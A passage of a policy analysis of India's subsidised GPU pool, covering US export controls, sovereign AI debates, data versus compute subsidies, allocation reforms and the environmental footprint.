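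The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put India's limit at 50,000 GPUs. Because the rule capped total computing power rather than the number of chips, the limit would have fallen to roughly 17,000 next-generation GPUs. The rule also barred American cloud companies from putting more than 7% of their computing power in any one middle-tier country, which might have restricted the Google and Amazon capacity that some providers resell.

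If BIS had enforced the rule, India might have reached its limit in 2026. The pool alone has up to 44,900 H100-equivalents, though chips already in the country wouldn't have counted towards the limit, and American cloud companies' chips would have come under separate terms. Yotta's planned order of 95,000 GPUs would have exceeded the limit several times over.

But the limit had an exception for companies approved by Washington, each of which could have bought up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*. That would have covered Yotta's order. India's main difficulty would have been its need for American permission. The Indian defence think tank IDSA argued in *Computational Resource Control* that middle-tier countries would have to coordinate with American export policy to get more computing.

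The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, so companies had to rely on BIS's assurance. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that it still wasn't enforcing the licence requirements for most destinations. The exception was chips for companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country such as China.

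### The rules in late 2026

BIS formally withdrew most of the tiered rule on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those five would pass chips on to other countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). India is in none of these groups, so its companies can generally import Nvidia's chips without a licence.

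However, part of the new rule applies in every country, including India. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS (2026) presented this as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on physical exports.

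BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals the total of about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work together as one.

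This could complicate the government's plan to let providers rent spare GPUs to customers anywhere in the world. A Chinese company could reach the threshold by renting less than a tenth of Yotta's H100s. Renting to a company in Singapore could also count if its parent is Chinese. The rule also covers later changes of use, so a provider can't avoid it by importing chips for Indian users and then finding a Chinese customer. A provider that broke the rule would risk losing access to new chips. That would be very serious for a company like Yotta, which is about to order tens of thousands.

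Chip sellers reacted quickly, and by 26 November they were warning specialist AI cloud companies against renting to Chinese firms, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). The rule probably doesn't affect Sarvam's hosting of Chinese models, since Sarvam isn't renting GPUs to the Chinese developers.

American policy has also changed direction several times in two years. In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to its *News and Updates*. Ten months later it restricted Chinese companies' use of the same chip in other countries' data centres. An Indian provider that buys GPUs today can't be sure what terms it will face when it replaces them in four years.

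### What the trade talks offer

A trade agreement could give India more certainty. In February 2026, India and the United States announced a framework for an interim deal. According to the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), the two countries will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs and other data-centre equipment, and will cooperate on export controls. India also agreed to remove import-licensing procedures that delay or limit purchases of American computing and communications equipment.

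These terms help India buy chips as long as the United States is willing to sell them. The statement includes no GPU quantity and no American commitment to keep exports licence-free. If anything, cooperation on export controls could give Washington more influence over how Indian data centres use their chips.

The deal also isn't finished. Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister, said in early December that the two sides had finalised it several times but that changes in American policy and law had delayed it (Times of Oman, *India-US trade deal finalised multiple times but changing US policies delayed progress*, 2026). A few days later he said they were close to "a good first tranche" (Prokerala, *India, US poised to finalise first tranche of bilateral trade pact*, 2026).

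The United Arab Emirates has a more explicit arrangement. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5 and approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without licences. The UAE in turn reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centres. India doesn't currently need such approval, but it has no similar written assurance if the rules tighten again.

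### The government's own machine

The government also plans to own some GPUs. MeitY's targets for the Mission include a "sovereign" facility with 3,000 of them. In August 2026, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government had ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaFLOPS for a data centre in Shastri Park, Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The data centre belongs to the National Informatics Centre (NIC), which runs computer systems for government departments.

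The government does not seem to have published the numerical precision behind the 1.1 exaFLOPS figure, so it is hard to tell how large the machine is. Chips calculate faster with lower-precision numbers, and makers often double the advertised speed by assuming sparsity, meaning that many of the values are zero and can be skipped.

| If the 1.1 exaFLOPS is a rate for | H100s needed | Compared with the pool's 44,900 H100-equivalents |
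|---|---|---|
| 64-bit numbers | About 16,400 | 37% |
| 16-bit numbers, without sparsity | About 1,110 | 2.5% |
| 16-bit numbers with sparsity, or 8-bit without | About 560 | 1.2% |
| 8-bit numbers, with sparsity | About 280 | 0.6% |

The 64-bit reading is very unlikely, although supercomputer rankings use that precision, because it implies a system equivalent to 16,400 H100s. At AceCloud's lowest price, that many H100s would cost about ₹4,600 crore, slightly more than the budget of the entire computing pillar. The new system is most likely equivalent to between 560 and 1,110 H100s. MeitY included sparsity when it rated its earlier machine, AIRAWAT, which favours the lower figure. Even at the higher figure, the new system would have about a quarter of the computing power that the government allotted to Sarvam.

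In September 2025 the Indian server maker Netweb announced a ₹1,734 crore order for the Mission's sovereign computing, which may be for the larger facility. Each server will have eight Nvidia B200s, according to Entrepreneur. If the order covers all 3,000 GPUs, that is about ₹58 lakh each, a plausible price for a B200 with its share of a server and networking.

The NIC system is probably only part of the 3,000-GPU plan, or separate from it, because 3,000 B200s would reach about 6.8 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision without sparsity, six times the NIC figure. They would equal about 6,800 H100s, two thirds more than Sarvam's allotment. If the government put them in one cluster, it could train a large model without renting GPUs.

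Unlike the pool, a state-owned machine would let the government decide who uses it without relying on a provider, and keep sensitive work, such as models trained on tax or health records, on its own premises. Netweb also designs and builds its servers in India, which adds some local engineering. But the GPUs inside them, the most valuable part, are still Nvidia's, so the government would face the same American rules when it needed new ones.

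### Could India make its own AI chips?

Under the National Supercomputing Mission, the government is supporting Indian processors and AI accelerators based on RISC-V, according to IANS. RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. It is open, so anyone can use it for free and no foreign company can stop an Indian designer by withdrawing a licence. But the designer still has to develop the chip, find a factory to make it and write software good enough to persuade developers to leave CUDA.

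Manufacturing is the harder problem. Tata Electronics is building a ₹91,526 crore plant in Gujarat that will be able to process 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month. It will use processes from 110 down to 28 nanometres. These numbers are now names for generations of technology more than real measurements, but a lower one means smaller transistors, so more of them fit on a chip. Nvidia stopped using 28 nanometres for its best GPUs about a decade ago:

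| Process | Nvidia GPU | Year | Transistors | Speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | Titan X | 2015 | 8 billion | Less than 0.01 |
| 12 nm | V100 | 2017 | 21 billion | 0.13 |
| 7 nm | A100 | 2020 | 54 billion | 0.32 |
| 5 nm class | H100 | 2022 | 80 billion | 1.00 |
| 5 nm class | B200 | 2024 | 208 billion | 2.28 |

Better design accounts for some of the improvement, so a new AI chip at 28 nanometres would be much faster than the Titan X, but it still couldn't come close to an H100. The Titan X has about 13 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the H100's 80 billion transistors would need about 6,000 square millimetres, seven times the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. Such a chip would also use far more electricity for the same work.

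Tata's plant won't supply the pool, but it can still be a good investment because cars, appliances and power equipment use huge numbers of chips made with older processes.

India can design more advanced chips than it can manufacture. IANS reported that designers with government support had sent 16 designs to manufacturers, which had made seven, and that the work included designs at 12 nanometres. The Tata plant won't be able to make those, so they will need a foreign factory. A 12-nanometre chip can't compete with a B200 for training, but it could be useful for inference. The American company Groq built a very fast inference chip with a 14-nanometre process. An Indian chip that ran small speech or translation models cheaply would suit many of the Mission's projects and is a more realistic goal than an Indian equivalent of the H100.

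India will very likely import the GPUs for its largest models well into the 2030s. By August 2026 the government had approved 12 semiconductor projects with a total investment of ₹1.64 lakh crore, and three had begun commercial production, but none appears to be a factory for the 7-nanometre or smaller processes that leading AI chips need. MeitY told the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that Indian chipmaking was "at a nascent stage".

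### The case for managed dependence

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) argue that India should buy the chips it can't make while building up strength elsewhere, an approach they call managed interdependence. They point out that even the leading powers rely on other countries, since the United States imports critical minerals for chips and China uses American semiconductor technology. Singh and Sengupta work for the consultancy Accenture but present the paper as their personal view.

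In a simple mathematical model of AI sovereignty, a government divides its budget among data, computing, models and "norms", which means making AI fit local languages and values. It should divide the money so that an extra rupee would add the same amount of sovereignty in each area. Data and computing also make each other more valuable, since a country needs both to train its own models. By this reasoning, India would be wrong to keep adding GPUs while neglecting data in Indian languages.

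The government also chooses how open to be to foreign technology, on a scale from 0 (isolation) to 1. Openness O brings benefits of g ln(1 + kO), which grow more slowly as openness increases, and a risk cost of pO, which grows steadily. The best level is where a little more openness adds as much benefit as risk:

O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, λ is its sensitivity to risk, and g and k set the size of the benefits. As p, the danger of relying on foreigners, rises, the best level of openness falls, but it reaches zero only when the danger is large compared with the benefits.

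The model helps organise the argument, but it doesn't prove that a middle course is right, because its result depends partly on the assumption that risk rises steadily with openness. An American export ban would instead be a rare event that hit the whole supply at once, and India's loss would depend on how many usable chips it already had. This is a good argument for the pool, which lets India build up a stock of GPUs while it can still buy them.

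Using AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs makes India less reliant on Nvidia but leaves it exposed to American export rules, which cover all three companies. China's Huawei is the main alternative outside American control, but the Indian government kept it out of the country's 5G networks and is unlikely to depend on it for AI.

### The charge that "sovereign AI" is a product

Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that technology companies have turned sovereignty into a product, selling "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres, and that this lets them define the word to suit themselves. They compare a map of sovereign AI projects that Nvidia showed investors in 2024 with a 1942 map by the oil company Esso that promoted the importance of oil. In the 20th century, Western oil companies held exclusive rights to land in the Middle East, and host governments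 had limited control over the industry on their own territory.

Nvidia markets its work with Yotta, E2E and Larsen & Toubro as support for the IndiaAI Mission and for India's "sovereign AI" datasets and models. It has a commercial interest in the idea, since a government that wants its own AI infrastructure buys GPUs that its companies might otherwise have rented abroad. Much of the pool's income also goes to chipmakers, because three years of rent on an H100 is only slightly more than its purchase price.

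Yew and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of sovereignty. One is control over what crosses a country's borders, including data. The pool improves this, because an Indian hospital can use an AI model without sending its patients' records abroad. Another is freedom from outside authority within the country's own territory. India is still exposed to such authority, because the November rule lets the US government restrict which customers can rent large numbers of GPUs in Mumbai.

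Yew and colleagues accept that the comparison with oil has limits. Oil companies extracted something the host country already had, whereas Nvidia sells India something it lacks. Nationalisation would also achieve less. Middle Eastern governments eventually took over their oil fields, which kept producing for decades. If India nationalised every GPU in the pool, it would own ageing chips and still need Nvidia for the next ones.

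The two papers disagree more about language than about policy. Singh and Sengupta also warn that India could acquire "sovereign inputs", such as public computing, without gaining lasting control over how its AI systems behave. Buying foreign chips makes sense for a country starting this late, and the pool has already helped Sarvam's engineers learn to train large models, a skill they would keep even if export rules tightened. But calling the hardware sovereign hides India's dependence on foreign suppliers, which is the risk that most needs attention. A written American commitment on chip supplies would probably improve India's security more than another 10,000 GPUs, although recent changes in US policy suggest that India shouldn't rely too heavily on that either.

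## Is computing power the right thing to subsidise?

Subsidising GPUs is worthwhile for researchers and small companies that couldn't otherwise afford to test their ideas. But India probably has a greater shortage of good data in its own languages than of chips, and a computing subsidy does little to fix that. Critics also object to how the government allocates GPU-hours and to its interest in large models.

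### The case for cheap GPUs

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. With the full subsidy, a team can rent eight H100s from the pool for a week for about ₹1.24 lakh. The same week would have cost ₹3.58 lakh at open-market rents in October 2026, so the team can try nearly three times as many ideas on the same budget.

This matters most to people without investors. According to figures from the Centre for Society and Policy, the portal had 194 users by November 2025, including 62 researchers and academic institutions, 22 students and 22 early-stage startups.

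Economists usually justify research subsidies by the benefits to people who didn't pay for the work. If a university publishes a speech model for Santali, any company can build on it. The argument is weaker for a startup that uses subsidised GPUs to build a private product. The Takshashila Institution points out that the pool doesn't require its users to share their models or datasets.

The government also gets this computing without buying hardware. *Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024) summarises meetings with officials, executives and researchers around the time the Mission began. Some feared that advanced chips would be obsolete within a few years, and that too few Indians would want them. Paying by the hour has so far protected the government from obsolescence. The fear of low demand was justified, since users were running only about 22% of the committed GPUs in early 2026.

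### Should the money go to data instead?

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, compares computing to a stove and data to the ingredients. Sahdev, a physicist at the University of North Carolina, argues that the stove gets cheaper every year without India's help, while Indian-language data gets scarcer for three reasons:

- Machine-written text is filling the web, and models that learn from it lose rare words and regional usages first.
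- Much of India's knowledge exists only in speech, and some languages are losing their last fluent speakers.
- Stricter privacy rules make it more expensive to collect text and recordings from people.

Sahdev would keep subsidising computing but spend any additional money on data. The government could pay people to record languages that have no written collections, and digitise court records, university theses and All India Radio's tapes. Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE made a similar point to Singh, saying that even 50,000 H100s won't help a developer who has too little Indian-language text to train on.

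*Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (Toppo, 2026) reports that Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology also considers data the biggest obstacle to using AI widely in India, ahead of computing and skills. Yet none of the four committee recommendations it lists is about data itself: data centres and AI laboratories, AI courses in schools, promotion of AI in colleges, and university fellowships and research.

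The best argument for subsidising data is that some of it can't be collected later. India will still be able to rent GPUs in 2030, but some of the people whose speech it could record now will have died by then. The datasets platform has only about 2% of the Mission's budget, which seems far too little to collect this data.

However, that share leaves out some of the spending on data. The foundation-model pillar's targets for 2025–26 included gathering and labelling data in 12 languages, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. MeitY also planned units in 50 ministries and departments to prepare government records for AI. But the constitution lists 22 languages, and the smallest, which need the work most, may not be among the 12.

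The Mission could pay for better data, including thousands of hours of recordings, without cutting any GPU-hours, because it had received less than 4% of its total budget by February 2026. Sahdev replies that small, slow projects are the first to be postponed when the yearly budget shrinks, and the government did halve the Mission's budget for 2026–27. Reserving money that can only be spent on data would be a sensible protection.

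Sahdev sees the requests sent to Bhashini, the government's translation platform, as a valuable record of how Indians use their languages. Bhashini reportedly handled about 2.5 billion requests in 2026, but some were probably automatic translations of web pages, which would teach a model little. The government would also need a clear rule on consent before it kept what people had typed or said.

Skilled people may be scarce too. Subbarao said India lacks researchers who work on new model designs, data selection and interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its answers), and that broad AI literacy programmes won't produce them. India spends only 0.64% of its GDP on research and development, according to the committee's report, cited by ThePrint. Cheap GPUs help a little, because engineers learn to train models through practice.

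### Is computing getting cheaper without help?

The rent for an H100 rose through much of 2026, although Sahdev calls the falling cost of computing the industry's most reliable trend. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed a 40% rise to demand for Anthropic's models and open models, and to AI companies that had raised money and wanted GPUs. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* gave the one-year contract prices behind that rise. List prices also rose that autumn, according to IntuitionLabs. The table adds median rents for two groups of older chips from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

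| Rent per GPU-hour | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Runpod list price | $3.29 (August 2026) | $3.99 (October 2026) | +21% |
| H100, Amazon prepaid blocks | $5.19 (August 2026) | $5.97 (October 2026) | +15% |
| Chips from 2020 to 2023, median | $1.35 (October 2024) | $1.60 (November 2026) | +19% |
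| Older chips, median | $1.77 (October 2024) | $1.06 (November 2026) | −40% |

Renting newer chips didn't avoid the increase. A B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes. It is 2.28 times as fast as an H100, so the computing an H100 does in an hour cost about $4.18 on a B200, compared with $2.74 on an H100 in October. The B200 does have other advantages, such as more memory.

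Sahdev's claim is about the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability, and it is much stronger in that form. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need about 65% less computing after a year. Even if rents rose by 40% that year, the cost would fall by about half.

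A ministry that wants a translation tool as good as last year's can expect to pay less for it, but a startup that has to keep up with its competitors can't expect to pay less, because their models are improving too. The pool protected such startups in 2026 because its rates fell while market rates rose.

Sahdev also describes the GPUs as a perishable good that India is buying. India hasn't bought the GPUs in the pool so far, but the criticism would apply to the government's plan to buy five years of GPU time in advance.

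### Would vouchers work better than a committee?

The Takshashila Institution calls the portal a silo, with fixed quotas, a limited choice of chips and no standard software interface that would let users move their work elsewhere. The vouchers it proposes would also work on global clouds such as Amazon's or Microsoft's, so a startup could rent GPUs through a dashboard it already uses.

In May 2024, before the portal existed, Mohanty suggested that the government consider fast-tracking vouchers for startups and researchers. He also described Open Cloud Compute, a plan by technologists in Bengaluru for a network of small data centres that follow shared standards, so that a small business could compare offers and combine services. The plan had 24 partners at the time, including Oracle, Dell, Tata and E2E Networks.

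Vouchers would be faster but more expensive, because the government would lose the low prices it gets through the tender:

| One H100 for one hour | Full price | User pays | State pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | ₹153 | ₹92 | ₹61 |
| With a voucher, at October 2026 market rent | ₹266 | ₹92 | ₹174 |

By July 2026 the government had approved 93.18 lakh GPU-hours for 237 projects. If all the chips were H100s, the state's bill for those hours would rise from about ₹57 crore to ₹162 crore. The Mission could easily afford this, since ₹162 crore is less than 4% of the computing budget. The extra cost is harder to justify for a model builder, because an allotment the size of Sarvam's would cost the state ₹311 crore instead of ₹110 crore.

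Vouchers also work only if cloud companies have capacity to rent. The Technology Express reported that on-demand capacity had sold out by around March 2026, so Takshashila's promise of instant access looks optimistic. If users spent their vouchers with Amazon or Microsoft, public money would deepen India's dependence on foreign clouds, though the pool already includes resold Amazon and Google capacity.

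A simpler reform would be to approve small requests automatically. This would remove much of the delay, because the committee now reviews every request for a subsidy, however small. At the H100 rate, the state would pay at most about ₹3.1 lakh on a request for 5,000 GPU-hours, so 1,000 such requests a year would cost at most ₹31 crore. Some people would waste the hours, and a few might try to resell them, but limiting each team to one grant would keep the losses small. Vouchers could then be an option for users who need a chip or software tool that the pool lacks.

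### A few strong teams or many small ones?

Hari Balaji of EY India uses "deserving players" to mean frontier startups, groups of universities and research laboratories. A team with a whole cluster can build things that ten teams sharing it equally can't.

Most of the subsidy already goes to model builders, but the government has spread it across 20 proposals. Giving each team as many GPU-hours as Sarvam received would take about 358 million, more than the whole pool could supply in a year. Sarvam's allotment was modest by the standards of the leading AI companies, so Balaji has a good case for choosing fewer model builders.

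IndiaAI could do this without taking GPUs away from small users. If 1,000 research teams each got 5,000 GPU-hours as the basic allotment that Subbarao wants, they would use 1.5% of the pool's yearly capacity. It could place these teams with the smaller providers and keep the few big clusters whole for large training runs.

The bigger danger of concentration is that officials may choose the wrong teams. BharatGen has the largest award, but its models have few independent test results. Subbarao's idea of tying further computing to results would suit the large awards as well as startups. The government could release computing hours in stages, with an outside test between training runs. But it would have to commit the money in advance, because a developer can't plan a large model around a budget that changes every year. Subbarao also asked for multi-year commitments for this reason.

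### Does India need large models at all?

Many public services need AI for narrow tasks, such as reading a form or answering questions about crop insurance, and a small model can often do them. *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper from IIT Madras by Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026), recommends that developers first decide what a system must do, then ask whether it needs AI and, if so, choose the smallest model that does the job with a margin for safety. It recommends making this the default for AI that serves the public.

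MeitY told the Standing Committee that the Mission aimed to develop models with more than 100 billion parameters. This target rewards size, whether or not the model is useful. Sarvam 105B meets it, but three much smaller open models scored higher than Sarvam 105B in Artificial Analysis' tests in April 2026.

Small models are also cheap enough for many teams to train. Training a model with two billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that is about 17,000 GPU-hours, less than half the average for an approved project, and it costs the user about ₹16 lakh after the full subsidy.

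But large models can help developers make better small ones through distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. An Indian team can use a foreign open model as the teacher for English or programming. Foreign models may work poorly as teachers for Manipuri or Santali, so a strong Indian model could be valuable even if few people used it directly. India would need only one or two such teachers, though, which is another reason to support fewer large projects.

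A subsidy also weakens the incentive to use computing frugally. A startup that pays ₹92 an hour has less reason to shrink its model than one that pays ₹266. Ravindran and colleagues raise the related worry that as AI becomes more efficient, people may use it so much more that total consumption still rises, and they propose capping that consumption. They don't oppose public computing, though, and call access to computing India's "major constraint" because the country's resources are so unevenly distributed.

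### When does a computing subsidy pay for itself?

Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this question. In it, one company owns a foundation model and the computers that run it. Two competing firms, such as makers of legal assistants, pay that company to fine-tune the model on their own data, then sell the resulting products to consumers.

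The quality of firm i's product is q = α + V, where α is the quality of the original model and V is the amount of data the firm uses for fine-tuning. More data creates two costs:

- The model's owner spends c_F × V² on computing.
- The firm spends c_V × V² on cleaning and preparing its data.

Because V is squared, each extra unit of data costs more than the last. Demand for a firm's product falls with its own price p and rises with its quality. It also depends on how the product compares with the rival's:

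d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θ_p(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θ_q(q₁ − q₂)

The two θ terms measure how strongly customers respond to differences in price and quality. The owner first sets its fees for fine-tuning and inference. The firms then choose how much data to use, see each other's quality, and set their prices.

If the government pays a share x of the computing cost, the owner cuts its fine-tuning fee, the firms use more data, and the products improve. Consumers always gain, but their gain exceeds what the state spends only if c_F + 2c_V is below a certain threshold and x isn't too high. When data is expensive to prepare, cheaper computing barely changes how much data firms use, so the state pays a lot for a small improvement.

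The algebra is simplest if customers ignore the rival product, which makes both θ terms zero. The threshold is then 1, and the best subsidy rate is (1 − c_F − 2c_V) ÷ 3c_F. The table shows the benefit to consumers per rupee of state spending in two invented examples. In the low-cost example, c_F is 0.2 and c_V is 0.3, so c_F + 2c_V is 0.8. In the high-cost example, both are 0.4, so the sum is 1.2.

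| Share of computing cost the state pays | Benefit per rupee, low costs | Benefit per rupee, high costs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | ₹1.13 | ₹0.73 |
| 40% | ₹1.09 | ₹0.70 |
| 60% | ₹0.97 | ₹0.62 |
| 100% | ₹0.72 | ₹0.47 |

In the low-cost example, India's standard 40% subsidy would be slightly above the best rate of 33% but still worthwhile, while the 100% reportedly available to some foundation-model builders would lose money. Chinese cities have chosen rates similar to India's standard one, with Beijing paying up to 30% of computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50%, according to Qian and colleagues. But the model's costs aren't in rupees, and nobody seems to have estimated them for India, so the table can't show whether 40% is right.

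The model fits only part of the Indian scheme. It covers fine-tuning, which Abhijeet Kate estimates is about a quarter of demand, but not basic research or government services. It also leaves out the value of published models and of the skills engineers gain, which are among the best reasons for a subsidy.

In the model, the owner may respond to a subsidy by raising its inference fee, which can leave the two firms worse off. The pool's providers can't easily take the subsidy from users by raising prices, because they rent out GPUs at rates fixed by tender.

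The most useful result for India is that a fall in data costs (c_V) does twice as much to make the subsidy worthwhile as an equal fall in c_F. Free, clean datasets in Indian languages would therefore increase the return on the GPUs, which supports Sahdev's call to spend more on data. But contrary to Sahdev, a subsidy in the model becomes more likely to pay for itself as computing gets cheaper, because firms respond to it more strongly.

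Qian and colleagues' policy advice doesn't always follow from their own results. They recommend computing subsidies for fields such as health care and finance because data there is expensive to prepare, but their own proof implies that a subsidy is least likely to be worth the money in those fields.

### How much electricity and water does the pool need?

A cluster of 1,024 GPUs in India would use 22.9 million litres of water a year and cause 13,795 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, according to Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*. The cluster is hypothetical. The calculation takes 128 servers with eight H100s each and assumes that they run at full power all year:

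1. Each server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers need 1.31 megawatts (MW).
2. Cooling and other equipment raise the total to 2.35 MW. This is a ratio of 1.8, typical of an ordinary data centre in a hot climate.
3. India's grid emits 670 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour on average, which gives the 13,795 tonnes.
4. The cooling system evaporates about two litres of water for each kilowatt-hour the servers use.

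Emissions and water use depend heavily on the building. In a new, efficient data centre with a ratio of 1.2, emissions would fall to about 9,200 tonnes. Immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in liquid, would cut water use by 98% in the paper's example for the United Arab Emirates. Location affects emissions even more. The same cluster would emit only 412 tonnes a year in Sweden, where most electricity comes from hydroelectric and nuclear plants. Keeping the computing in India therefore does real environmental harm unless providers buy cleaner electricity.

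An average project in the pool, with 39,300 GPU-hours, would have a modest footprint of about 60 tonnes of emissions and 100,000 litres of water. If all 38,231 chips were H100s running at full power, the pool would need about 88 MW. Actual demand is surely lower, because many of the chips are idle.

India's data centres already draw 1,020 MW, and MeitY's most senior civil servant told the Standing Committee that this would double within two years, according to ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand*. Demand could reach 4,000 to 5,000 MW in five years, and the government had no plan to meet it. The committee has also warned about the water that large GPU clusters need.

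Syed and colleagues estimate that India's data centres used about 150 billion litres of water in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the 1,020 MW, because it implies about 17 litres per kilowatt-hour, several times the rate in their own calculation. The national figure may include water used by power stations. Local shortages matter more than the national total, because a data centre that evaporates water in a dry district competes with nearby farms and households for it.

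The pool is a small part of this problem. Reliance's planned data centre in Jamnagar would draw one gigawatt, more than ten times as much as the whole pool at full power. The government is encouraging more such projects with a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. But the government has some direct influence through the pool, because it sets the terms of the tender. It could require providers to report their electricity and water use, as Syed and colleagues recommend for water, and favour bidders that need less of both.
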